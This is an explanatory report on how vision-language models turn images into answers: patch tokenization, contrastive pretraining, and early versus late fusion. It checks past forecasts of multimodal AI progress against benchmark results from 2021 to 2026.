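# Technical bottlenecks and progress rates of vision-language models

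## How a vision-language model turns an image into an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. If a user gives it a photograph of a restaurant bill and asks for the total, it writes a figure. People also use VLMs to describe photographs, extract data from charts and forms, and operate software from screenshots. VLMs are a type of multimodal model, meaning a model that handles more than one kind of data, which may include video or sound. Most VLMs are extensions of large language models, the text systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

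*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, divides the usual design into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The language model receives only a list of vectors (rows of numbers) that another network has computed from the picture, so any information it uses from the image must come through that list. Much of the argument about why VLMs improved quickly at some tasks and slowly at others is about how those vectors are produced.

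### From pixels to visual tokens

Language models work on tokens. Software splits a text into words and pieces of words and swaps each one for a vector, its embedding. The network that processes these vectors is nearly always a transformer, a stack of layers in which an operation called attention lets each vector take in information from the others. Attention compares every item with every other item, so its cost rises with the square of their number, and an ordinary photograph has a million pixels or more. Treating each pixel as a word is impractical. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, got around this by cutting the image into square patches and treating each patch as a word. With patches of P by P pixels, an image of H by W pixels yields

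$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. Take a square image of 1008 by 1008 pixels and patches 14 pixels wide, the size that Alibaba's Qwen team gives in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) for a model whose weights anyone can download. That makes 72 × 72 = 5,184 patches.

Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 588 numbers. A learned matrix maps them to a vector, which is 1,280 numbers long in Qwen2.5-VL, and the model also encodes the patch's position in the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the network in the original design starts with almost no built-in knowledge of two-dimensional space, so it has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

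The vectors then pass through the rest of the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into a list of vectors. By the end, each vector reflects its surroundings as well as its own patch. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder has 32 layers. Full attention among 5,184 patches would take about 26.9 million comparisons per layer, so 28 of the layers restrict attention to windows of 8 by 8 patches. The example image divides into 81 windows, which reduces the comparisons to about 332,000 per layer. Only the other four layers directly compare patches in different windows.

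The next layers, called the connector, convert the encoder's vectors into inputs the language model accepts. In Qwen2.5-VL, the connector joins the vectors from each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one vector of 5,120 numbers and passes it through a small two-layer network. The output, one visual token, has the same width as the language model's word embeddings (8,192 numbers in the largest version). The 5,184 patches therefore become 1,296 visual tokens, a 36 by 36 grid in which each cell covers 28 by 28 pixels. On the photographed bill, a digit 20 pixels tall might fit inside one cell or straddle four, and some of its detail may be lost in this conversion.

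The figure of 1,296 visual tokens is a design choice. Qwen2.5-VL uses more tokens for larger images, so doubling both sides would quadruple the count. Google's Gemma 3 uses a fixed number. Its encoder makes 4,096 patches from an 896-by-896-pixel image and then averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) gives the figures for LLaVA-1.5, an older academic model, and for InternVL3.5, which can also split a large picture into several views and encode each separately. The four designs compare as follows for the 1008-pixel image.

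| Model | Pixels per side after resizing | Patches | Visual tokens | Original pixels per side behind one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 | 576 | 576 | 42 |
| InternVL3.5 (single view) | 448 | 1,024 | 256 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 | 896 | 4,096 | 256 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1008 | 5,184 | 1,296 | 28 |

Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 produce the same number of tokens here, though Gemma 3's encoder processes four times as many pixels before the averaging. Patch size also affects the token count. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists 16-pixel patches for the later Qwen3-VL, which would use roughly a thousand visual tokens for the same picture.

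### From visual tokens to an answer

The language model needs no special machinery to take in the visual tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), in a summary of Qwen2.5-VL, explains that they enter the input sequence just as word embeddings do. For the bill, the sequence has 1,296 visual tokens followed by the question's tokens. The preceding model, described in *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), adds one marker before the image and one after it, which would bring the image's total to 1,298 tokens. It also numbers visual tokens by row and column, so the image uses only 36 position numbers and the question continues from there.

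The language model now computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary (151,646 entries in Qwen2.5-VL), picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Write V for the visual tokens, Q for the question and a₁ to a_L for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then

$$p(a \mid V, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(a_i \mid V, Q, a_{<i})$$

where a_{<i} stands for the part of the answer already written. Every factor can depend on the image and on the words, but nothing in the formula fixes how much each contributes. A bill for two main courses has a plausible total even for someone who has not looked at it. A model can produce such a figure from its language prior, meaning what it would answer from the text and its general knowledge alone.

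Visual tokens also occupy memory until the model finishes answering, so adding more of them to preserve detail increases the memory needed for every question. A second route from the encoder to the language model can carry more detail without lengthening the sequence. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that keeps the encoder, connector and language model but also feeds features from several encoder layers into corresponding layers of the language model, a technique called DeepStack. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes trying DeepStack but leaving it out of the final model.

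### Learning from captions

An untrained encoder produces vectors that carry no useful meaning for a language model. The standard remedy goes back to CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first had a network predict each image's caption word by word, but it learned slowly because the text people write next to pictures varies so much that the exact words are hard to guess. So they chose an easier task, matching each image in a batch to its caption. In a simple version of the system, switching from predicting words to matching made learning about four times as efficient.

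This is contrastive learning. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce one vector per item, and training pulls the vectors of true pairs together while pushing those of false pairs apart. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes about 1.07 billion possible pairings with only 32,768 right ones among them. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. With B for the number of pairs in the batch, it is

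$$-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here x_i is the vector of image i and y_i the vector of its caption, both scaled to length one so that their dot product measures similarity from −1 to 1. The number t, which the model learns during training, magnifies differences in similarity. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image i from all those in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption i. If t is 10 and there are only two captions, with similarities of 0.3 (the true one) and 0.1, the first fraction is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88. Training adjusts the vectors to bring this closer to 1.

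Zhai and colleagues proposed a variant, SigLIP, that treats each pairing as a separate yes-or-no question and so needs less memory. Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP encoder, and Qwen3-VL uses its successor. Training with either loss favours features that distinguish one caption from another. If captions hardly ever mention that a cup stands 40 centimetres from the edge of a table, encoding that distance barely reduces the loss at this stage.

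### Learning to answer questions

CLIP could score how well a text fits an image, but it could not generate text. To add that ability, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Flamingo*, joined a contrastive encoder to a language model of up to 70 billion parameters and kept the weights of both fixed during training. A connector reduced each image to 64 visual tokens, and new layers between those of the language model let the text draw on them. To preserve the language model's abilities, each new layer had a gate that started at zero, so the system initially behaved exactly like the original model. The team trained the new parts on captioned images and videos and on about 43 million web pages, with images kept in their original positions within the text. Flamingo could then perform a new visual task given a few examples in the prompt.

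*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which simplified the design and changed the training data. It used a single matrix as the connector. The first training stage updated only this matrix, using 595,000 captioned images. The second updated the matrix and the language model together, using 158,000 examples that each paired a request about an image with a good reply. This second stage, called instruction tuning, teaches a model that can continue a text about a picture to answer what the user asked. The loss includes only the tokens of the answer.

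Liu and colleagues generated the examples with a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text. For each image, they gave it captions written by people and the coordinates of boxes around the objects, and had it write conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions. One question was what challenges face the people loading a black SUV in an underground garage, and the answer was that they have to fit in all their suitcases and backpacks. GPT-4 wrote this without the picture, so it could only guess at details missing from the captions and boxes. *To See is to Believe* (2023) criticised such data for this reason and built a replacement set with GPT-4V, the version that accepts images.

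Later developers used the same training recipe at a larger scale. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL's encoder on around 600 billion tokens, then the whole model on another 800 billion. Finally, they tuned the language model on instructions that now covered reading documents, comparing images and operating a phone. For Qwen2.5-VL, the team increased the training data to about four trillion tokens and trained a new encoder from scratch.

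### Late and early fusion

Flamingo, LLaVA and the Qwen models described so far use late fusion, which joins a separately trained vision encoder to a trained language model. Early fusion trains one model on images and text together from the start. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) adds a middle category for designs that inject visual features into inner layers, which would include Flamingo. This section counts Flamingo as late fusion because the timing of the training matters more here than where visual features enter the model.

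The best-known early example is Meta's Chameleon, which *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes as mixed-modal from the beginning. A separate tokenizer converts each image into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, as is done with text. A single transformer is then trained on about 10 trillion tokens of text, code and images, according to *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024). Because the model handles images and text as the same kind of token, it can also generate images, at 1,024 tokens each. Other early-fusion models keep image patches as continuous vectors. In the version described in *More Than Seeing* (2026), patches and text tokens enter a single network trained from scratch, with the loss computed only on the text.

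Early fusion is appealing because joint training lets the text shape visual processing from the first step, whereas a contrastive encoder fixes what to keep from an image before anyone asks a question about it. Late fusion takes less compute to try because it reuses two trained networks; Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA on eight graphics processors. The STEP3 team has some evidence that preparing the encoder separately still helps. It compared an encoder already aligned with language against DINOv3, which learned from images alone, and the DINOv3 version trained slowly even though a long stage of joint training was to follow. But both versions started with a trained encoder, so the comparison doesn't show how a model without one would have done. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) favours early fusion on scaling, based on experiments that include direct comparisons at under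 two billion parameters.

The distinction between early and late fusion is also not always sharp. Qwen2.5-VL counts as late fusion because it starts from a trained language model, but for much of its training the encoder, connector and language model all learn together.

### Capability lag and release delay

"Slow progress" in VLMs can refer to a capability lag or a release delay. A capability lag is how much later a model reaches a given level in one domain than in another, for example in reading a wiring diagram than in reading a written description of the same circuit. A release delay is the time between a laboratory showing an ability and the public being able to use it.

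GPT-4 shows how easily a release delay can be mistaken for a capability lag. When Liu and colleagues built LLaVA in the spring of 2023, OpenAI had already published examples of GPT-4 answering questions about images, but the version open to outsiders took only text. To compare LLaVA with it, they had to copy GPT-4's answers from OpenAI's paper. By November, *To See is to Believe* was using GPT-4V directly on images. An outsider who tested only what was available would have recorded GPT-4's vision as arriving months after its language, and might well have blamed the difficulty of vision when the gap was a release delay. There was also a capability lag at the time. Liu and colleagues wrote that earlier multimodal models usually did worse on multimodal tasks than on language-only ones.

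The difference between a release delay and a capability lag matters a great deal to forecasters. A company can end a release delay whenever it chooses, so the delay's length is weak evidence of how fast the underlying models improve. A capability lag closes only when the encoder, the data or the training changes. Measuring that lag requires some judgement about what counts as "the same level" in two domains. It also requires dates of one kind, either when a laboratory first showed each ability or when each reached users.

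## What forecasters expected and what happened

VLMs can lag in one domain relative to another without having improved more slowly than expected. The claim that they have improved more slowly than expected is better tested against forecasts that specified a measure and a date in advance than against people's memories of what they expected. Several sets of AI forecasts were recorded this way and later checked, but only a small part of each concerns vision, and that part doesn't show a general shortfall.

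### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Entrants predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Entrants gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their confidence as well as their central estimates.

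Two of the benchmarks contain only text. MATH consists of mathematics contest problems without answer options, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two are visual. Something Something v2 is a set of short videos of people handling everyday objects, and the system has to choose the right label for the action, such as pushing something from left to right. Adversarial CIFAR-10 uses tiny pictures in ten categories, including cats and trucks. An attacker slightly alters the pixels to cause mistakes, and the score is the share of pictures the system still classifies correctly.

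Forecasters predicted that the best system would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and it scored 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. On video recognition they predicted 73.0%, and the result was narrowly higher at 75.3%. Only adversarial CIFAR-10 fell short, with a forecast of 70.4% and a result of 66.6%. The two text results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The two visual results were some way from the centre, but in a range the forecasters had considered possible.

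The size of the MATH error depends heavily on the question's closing date. Google released Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, that same day. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) puts the previous record at 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution entrants could submit, which made some of them look more certain than they were. That limit can't explain the whole error, because Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, for a MATH forecast without it, and Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

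MATH scores also had more room to improve. The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and few people had tried the benchmark. Scores on another new test, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters already expected more than 70% on both visual benchmarks, so scores there could not beat the forecasts by 40 points.

Neither visual question was specifically about VLMs. A specialist model, built for a single vision task, can answer both by choosing from a fixed list of labels, without a language model. One result was slightly ahead of forecast and the other, on adversarial CIFAR-10, was slightly behind. Adversarial CIFAR-10 is an unusual vision test because it measures resistance to deliberate attack, so its result is weak evidence of how well a model interprets ordinary pictures. Steinhardt took that result as a sign of slow progress on robustness, and he counted video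 among the capabilities that had advanced faster than expected.

*AI Forecasting Two Years In* scores only the MATH and MMLU forecasts, which Steinhardt considered the most notable of the four, and gives no new results for the two vision benchmarks, video and adversarial images. The best MATH score had reached 69.6% by June 2023. Steinhardt's own forecasts, published in July 2022, did fairly well, with the MATH result at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU result.

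For his MATH forecast, Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and more training on mathematical text, and thought a gain of 14 points over the year was easy to imagine. The actual gain was 18 points. He had overlooked that developers usually train larger models on more data. The method is useful, but he applied it only to text, so there is no equivalent account of what he thought would slow or speed up progress in vision.

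### Computer use in 2025

In a later survey, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. The one with a visual component was OSWorld, a set of 361 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The best score was 24.5% when the survey opened. The median forecast was 60%, and the result was 72.6%.

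Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, reviewed the survey in 2026 and at first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3%, so it called the median forecast fairly close. A later correction to that result doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. Forecasters had expected a gain of 35.5 points in the year, and the actual gain was 48.1.

Among the other four benchmarks, forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against 40.7%), and RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. They underestimated Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a prominent coding benchmark where systems fix problems in real software, they predicted 88% and the result was 80.9%. Results were therefore above the forecast on the benchmark most closely tied to vision and below it on SWE-bench Verified, which is the opposite of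 what should have happened if vision had been the main thing holding models back.

The forecasters were also unusually optimistic about AI in general. Most of the 421 came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A result that beats this group's median forecast is therefore stronger evidence against a slowdown than one that beats the median forecast of a group of sceptics.

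A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and on OSWorld they disagreed about vision. Those with high forecasts tended to see the remaining obstacles as engineering problems that more time and effort would solve. Those with low forecasts argued that the tasks required multimodal skills, which language models tended to lack. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks the second group overstated its argument, because an agent can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface.

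This makes the result harder to interpret, because an agent that adds page numbers by running a script gives little evidence that it can find the right menu in a screenshot. The cautious forecasters may have been right that models were weak at vision but overestimated how much the benchmark depended on it.

OSWorld also changed during the year. A major update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, and the maintainers later rewrote another 10% of the instructions. Epoch AI points out that if errors in the old tasks had made some of them needlessly hard or impossible, fixing those errors would raise scores without any improvement in the models. This may explain some of the 48-point gain.

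As a group, the forecasters weren't overconfident about OSWorld. Of respondents' 127 valid 80% intervals, 85.8% contained the result. But Epoch AI's appendix still uses 66.3% when it discusses the benchmark, so the 85.8% figure probably predates the correction.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave another forecast for the same benchmark, OSWorld, as part of a detailed story of AI development up to the arrival of superintelligence. It predicted that computer-using agents would score 65% in mid-2025, compared with 38% for Operator, OpenAI's agent at the time, and 70% for a skilled person who is not an expert.

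Progress at first looked much too slow to match the forecast. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), an online post from July, reported a best score of 45.2% and suggested that the scenario's benchmark milestones might take six months to reach instead of three. One of the scenario's authors replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August, but agreed that people should slightly lengthen their timelines in light of the figures.

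Scores then rose quickly. According to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 62% on 29 September. On 3 October, exactly six months after the scenario came out, an agent built on GPT-5 reached 70%. The post concludes that the forecast was late by weeks.

A commenter objected that these scores came from OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of the benchmark, while the forecast referred to the original. The commenter guessed that the best score on the original was only about 55.6%, which would make the forecast's error much larger. The post's author replied that skilled people score around 70% on both versions and that some systems scored lower on the revised one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from 28% to 36%, but Operator fell from 38% to 31%. Changing the version could therefore move a system's score by seven or eight points in either direction, more than the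 three points between Sonnet 4.5 and the forecast. The forecast was somewhat early, but these figures are too imprecise to measure the delay to within weeks.

*AI 2027* also predicted 80% on OSWorld for early 2026. Agents were still more than seven points short when the year began, based on the 72.6% score used to resolve AI Digest's question.

The scenario also made a qualitative prediction about computer use. Companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but the agents would struggle to find many users. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) rates this prediction correct. It cites ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 with an animation of the agent booking a trip. The project's members were grading their own prediction, and it was not very demanding. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's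 schedule* had already argued that some of the scenario's predictions about agents were true of existing products when the scenario was published.

The AI Futures Project estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. Applying that number to vision would be a mistake because the number combines categories that include computing power, company revenue and coding, and seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power.

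Progress on OSWorld was faster than the median respondent to AI Digest's survey had predicted and a little slower than *AI 2027* had predicted. *AI 2027* made its forecast with Operator's 38% already known, while the survey gave its respondents 24.5% as the best score.

### Expectations without a score attached

Some of the more optimistic forecasts for multimodal models included no numbers. One example is *Gemini will bring the next big timeline update*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate when advanced AI will arrive. The post predicted that Gemini, which Google was then developing, would show whether training on several kinds of data at once made a model more intelligent.

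The author argued against late fusion, saying that an encoder such as CLIP can represent only what captions commonly describe. In the author's view, connecting one to a language model and fine-tuning "only adds eyes or ears or gears". The author expected early fusion to do more, because images and video contain many small problems, and learning to solve them might produce abilities the model could use elsewhere. If the AI boom fizzled out, the author thought a likely reason would be that multimodal training brought little benefit or required too much computing power.

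One respondent agreed that Gemini would be informative but not that so much depended on it, because developers could also improve language models with software that made them reason in steps and call other programs, including ones that generate and interpret images. On this view, a language model can use visual knowledge without containing it.

The post named no benchmark or score, so it cannot fairly be judged right or wrong. Even a very good Gemini would not have settled its central claim, because Google could have improved the data, model size and training method at the same time. Testing the claim requires two models that differ only in whether they learned from images and text together. The sharpest jump during AI Digest's survey fits the reply better. It came with OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

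In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, an imagined account of each year from 2022 to 2026. For 2023, he wrote that "the multimodal transformers are now even bigger", with the largest having about half a trillion parameters and costing hundreds of millions of dollars to train. He was right that leading models would be multimodal, as GPT-4 was, but OpenAI didn't disclose its size, so outsiders can't check the parameter count. He predicted the scale of these models but not how accurately they would interpret images.

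*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024. The yearly counts add up to 19 correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct and seven wrong, out of 35. (The post's own totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) The grader, who spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, had the impression that Kokotajlo had been too cautious about capabilities. When asked what he would change for 2025 and 2026, however, Kokotajlo said mainly that he would put less emphasis on AI systems playing video games. In *AI 2027*, he and his co-authors imagined a leading agent in early 2026 that still couldn't beat games it hadn't played before.

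### How much of the record concerns vision

The table below gives the forecasts in order of subject. "Faster" means that progress outran the forecast.

| Forecast | Due | Predicted | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021 contest | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Faster, by 37.6 points |
| MMLU, 2021 contest | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Faster, by 10.4 points |
| Something Something v2, 2021 contest | June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Faster, by 2.3 points |
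| Adversarial CIFAR-10, 2021 contest | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Slower, by 3.8 points |
| OSWorld, AI Digest survey | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Faster, by 12.6 points |
| OSWorld, *AI 2027* | End of August 2025 | 65% | About 62% on 29 September and 70% on 3 October, on the revised version | Slower, by about a month |
| OSWorld, *AI 2027* | Early 2026 | 80% | 72.6% at the end of 2025 | Behind as the period began |
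| Computer-using assistants, *AI 2027* | Mid-2025 | Widely advertised, little used | Correct, according to its authors | None |
| Multimodal transformers, *What 2026 Looks Like* | 2023 | About 500 billion parameters | GPT-4 took images; size undisclosed | Unknown |
| Gemini, LessWrong post | No date | New abilities from joint training | No agreed measure | Unknown |

Only three of the benchmarks in the table involve images, and one of them, OSWorld, also tests planning and software use. None of the forecasts is about how well VLMs answer questions about photographs, charts or diagrams, the central ability people usually have in mind when they say these models see poorly.

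Larger collections of AI forecasts do little to fill the gap. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed questions that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned in 2019 from the forecasting site Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Some of the biggest surprises concerned the best scores on text and image benchmarks. This suggests that image models also improved faster than expected at the time, although a surprise could also be a score below the forecast.

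Other collections suggest that forecasters expected more progress than occurred. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at all 259 Metaculus questions on AI and found weak evidence of this. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, checked public statements about what AI would do by 2025 and found that most had been too optimistic. She notes that people who make striking claims about the near future tend to expect the most from it. Hardly any of the claims she checked concerned vision.

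The impression that vision has disappointed may come partly from comparing it with text. In June 2022, the best MATH score was nearly 38 points above its forecast, while the best video recognition score was about two points above its own. People who expected vision to improve as fast as text would have found it slow, even where it kept up with its forecasts. Slower progress than text would be a capability lag, and measuring it requires scores on the visual tasks themselves.

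## Progress on still images, 2023 to 2026

No single test of how well VLMs interpret images covers the whole period from 2023 to 2026 well. Models came close to the top score on the best-known test by 2025, and several of the harder tests date only from 2026. The record therefore consists of one long series of results on exam questions, a few shorter series, and some detailed one-time measurements from autumn 2026.

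### University exam questions

The long series comes from MMMU, which university researchers released in November 2023. It has about 11,500 questions from university exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, each with at least one picture. One question shows several musical intervals on a stave, and the model has to identify the wrong one. Others use circuit diagrams, chemical structures or medical scans.

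GPT-4V scored about 56% when the benchmark came out. OpenAI reported 78.2% for its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and 84.2% for GPT-5 in August 2025. Final-year students in the relevant subjects scored between 76.2% and 88.6% on the same questions. In less than two years, models went from well below the lowest student score to near the highest.

MMMU scores rose 22 points in the first ten months and six in the next eleven. This is weak evidence that progress slowed, because a model scoring 84% has few questions left to get right, and some of those may have faulty answers. By then MMMU was close to saturation, the point at which scores are too high to distinguish between models.

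Developers have since moved to a harder revision, MMMU-Pro. In September 2026, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading AI systems on 55 benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, but gave no separate score for it. The nearest equivalent is the paper's scientific reasoning category, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, scored 86.8, the other five systems scored between 80.5 and 82.3, and people scored 88.6.

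An MMMU score can rise because a model has learned more chemistry, even if it interprets diagrams no better than before. A separate problem is that some of the score may not depend on seeing the image at all. Later tests were designed to depend less on academic knowledge.

### Puzzles and names

BabyVision, published in January 2026, has 388 visual tasks that need hardly any schooling, such as following one line through a tangle to find where it ends. Adults got 94.1% right, and the best model got 49.7%. With 388 tasks, the model's score has a margin of error of about five points in either direction, far smaller than the 44-point gap.

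GPT-5 had reached 84.2% on MMMU five months earlier. Models could thus answer illustrated exam questions about as well as strong students, yet they failed half of a set of puzzles that most adults find easy. If "the same level" means the human level, models' visual capabilities clearly lagged on questions that depend almost entirely on looking, compared with questions that draw on study.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, followed with WorldVQA in February. It tests whether a model can name the specific thing in a picture, such as a dog's breed rather than just "a dog". The best model scored 47.4%. That result is harder to interpret than BabyVision's because the obstacle may be missing knowledge. A person with excellent eyesight would also fail to name a breed they had never seen. In the summer Moonshot added PerceptionBench, which tests basic acts of perception one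 at a time.

Rasheed and colleagues used all three benchmarks in September but merged them with others into broad categories, so their results can't be compared directly with the earlier 49.7% and 47.4%. In the categories closest to BabyVision, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.1 on fine-grained discrimination, against 96.5 for people, and 81.1 on visual logic, against 87.0. On visual recognition, which is closer to WorldVQA, it scored 77.0, against 98.9 for people. Much of the gap on puzzles seems to have closed during the year, and less of the gap on naming things, but the size of each change is unclear because the other tests in each category may be easier.

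### Finding mistakes in furniture

Epoch AI's Furniture Assembly Benchmark gives a direct comparison over ten months. Greg Burnham and a colleague first thought of having models give furniture assembly instructions for a person to follow, but the results were often chaotic, according to the Greek newspaper Proto Thema (*Μπορεί η AI να συναρμολογήσει ένα έπιπλο IKEA;*). They had the model inspect the assembly instead, which they thought was closer to real use, since an assembly mistake does little harm if someone notices it in time.

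The researchers bought three pieces of IKEA furniture of differing difficulty, according to the company's own complexity index, and began to assemble them, making some mistakes on purpose. The benchmark consists of 60 photographs taken during assembly. Some show correct work, and others show a visible error, such as a part fitted the wrong way round. The Spanish technology site Xataka explains that the researchers sometimes kept building after a mistake, so a model can't find every error by checking only the latest step.

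For each photograph, the model receives IKEA's manual, a zoom tool and a Python interpreter for running short programs it writes. It has to match the manual's line drawings to real parts seen from an awkward angle, work out which steps the builder has completed and decide whether any went wrong. If it reports an error, it must identify the step and describe the problem. A roughly correct description is enough for credit, according to IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*, a Chinese news report on the benchmark.

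The leading model of November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 28%. When Epoch AI published the benchmark on 23 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, Claude Fable 5.1 70% and Claude Opus 5 61%. Astra was also the fastest model tested, with a median time of three minutes per photograph. That was two to ten times faster than earlier leaders, but still slow for someone waiting for an answer in the middle of hands-on work.

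Sixty photographs is a small sample. If each counts as one right or wrong answer, 80% means 48 correct, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%, and 28% means 17 correct, with an interval of about 18% to 41%. These intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is real for photographs of this kind. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is only six photographs and could be partly luck. The true intervals are wider than these because the photographs come from just three pieces of furniture, and a model that misunderstands one manual may get many of them wrong. Epoch AI, quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini*, gives a similar warning about applying the results to other physical tasks.

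Some of the gain may have come from better decisions about when to report a fault. According to IT之家, Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen models nearly always treated a piece as faulty and then looked for the fault, while earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic often found nothing. Correcting either habit could raise a model's score considerably without the model seeing any more detail, because reporting faults too often causes errors on correctly built pieces and reporting them too rarely causes errors on faulty ones.

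Difficulty for the models was not clearly related to IKEA's complexity index. It depended more on how subtle the error was, the camera angle, and how far the builder had continued after making it. This suggests that finding the evidence in the picture was harder than following a long manual.

The benchmark also provides one of the few direct estimates of a capability lag in vision. Kimi K3, the best Chinese open-weight model tested, was about seven months behind the leading models on furniture, compared with about 4.4 months on Epoch AI's general measure of capability. The difference of two and a half months depends on the same 60 photographs, so its exact size means little, but it suggests that visual reasoning is a relative weakness. Two other popular Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3, did not accept images.

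### Six systems on 55 benchmarks

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* is much broader than any of these tests. Rasheed and colleagues grouped its 55 benchmarks into 34 capabilities. They tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.8-Max and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with the same instructions and images, generally using the strongest reasoning setting that suited the task. Where possible, they also included scores for people and for a reference model, usually a specialist.

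Reading is the most mature of these abilities. On text recognition, Astra scored 98.1, people scored 98.0, and the weakest system scored 93.8. All six systems beat the human score of 89.3 on documents and charts, though the weakest did so by only 0.2 points. Only Astra reached the human level on spatial reasoning in flat images, which might have looked like a lasting weakness a year earlier. It scored 96.0 and people scored 95.8, while the next system scored 89.1.

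Astra also did well at locating things. In object detection, a model draws a box around every object of a given kind, for instance in a photograph of a crowd. The study counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true box sufficiently, which it measures as

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area the two boxes share}}{\text{area they cover together}}$$

with 0.5 as the threshold. Astra scored 89.1 and Qwen 3.8-Max 87.0, both above the specialist's 78.4. Claude Fable 5 scored only 31.1, so the ability was far from universal. For segmentation, which requires the object's outline, Astra scored 81.3 and the specialist 77.0.

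The results were much worse when a model had to measure the scene. In reconstruction, which means working out a scene's three-dimensional shape from several photographs, Astra's error was 1.40, about 2.3 times the specialist's 0.61. In depth estimation, a model estimates how far each point in a picture is from the camera. Averaged over the points, Astra's error was 63% of the true distance and the specialist's was 44%. Astra's depth maps captured the general layout of a room but smoothed over fine surfaces and edges.

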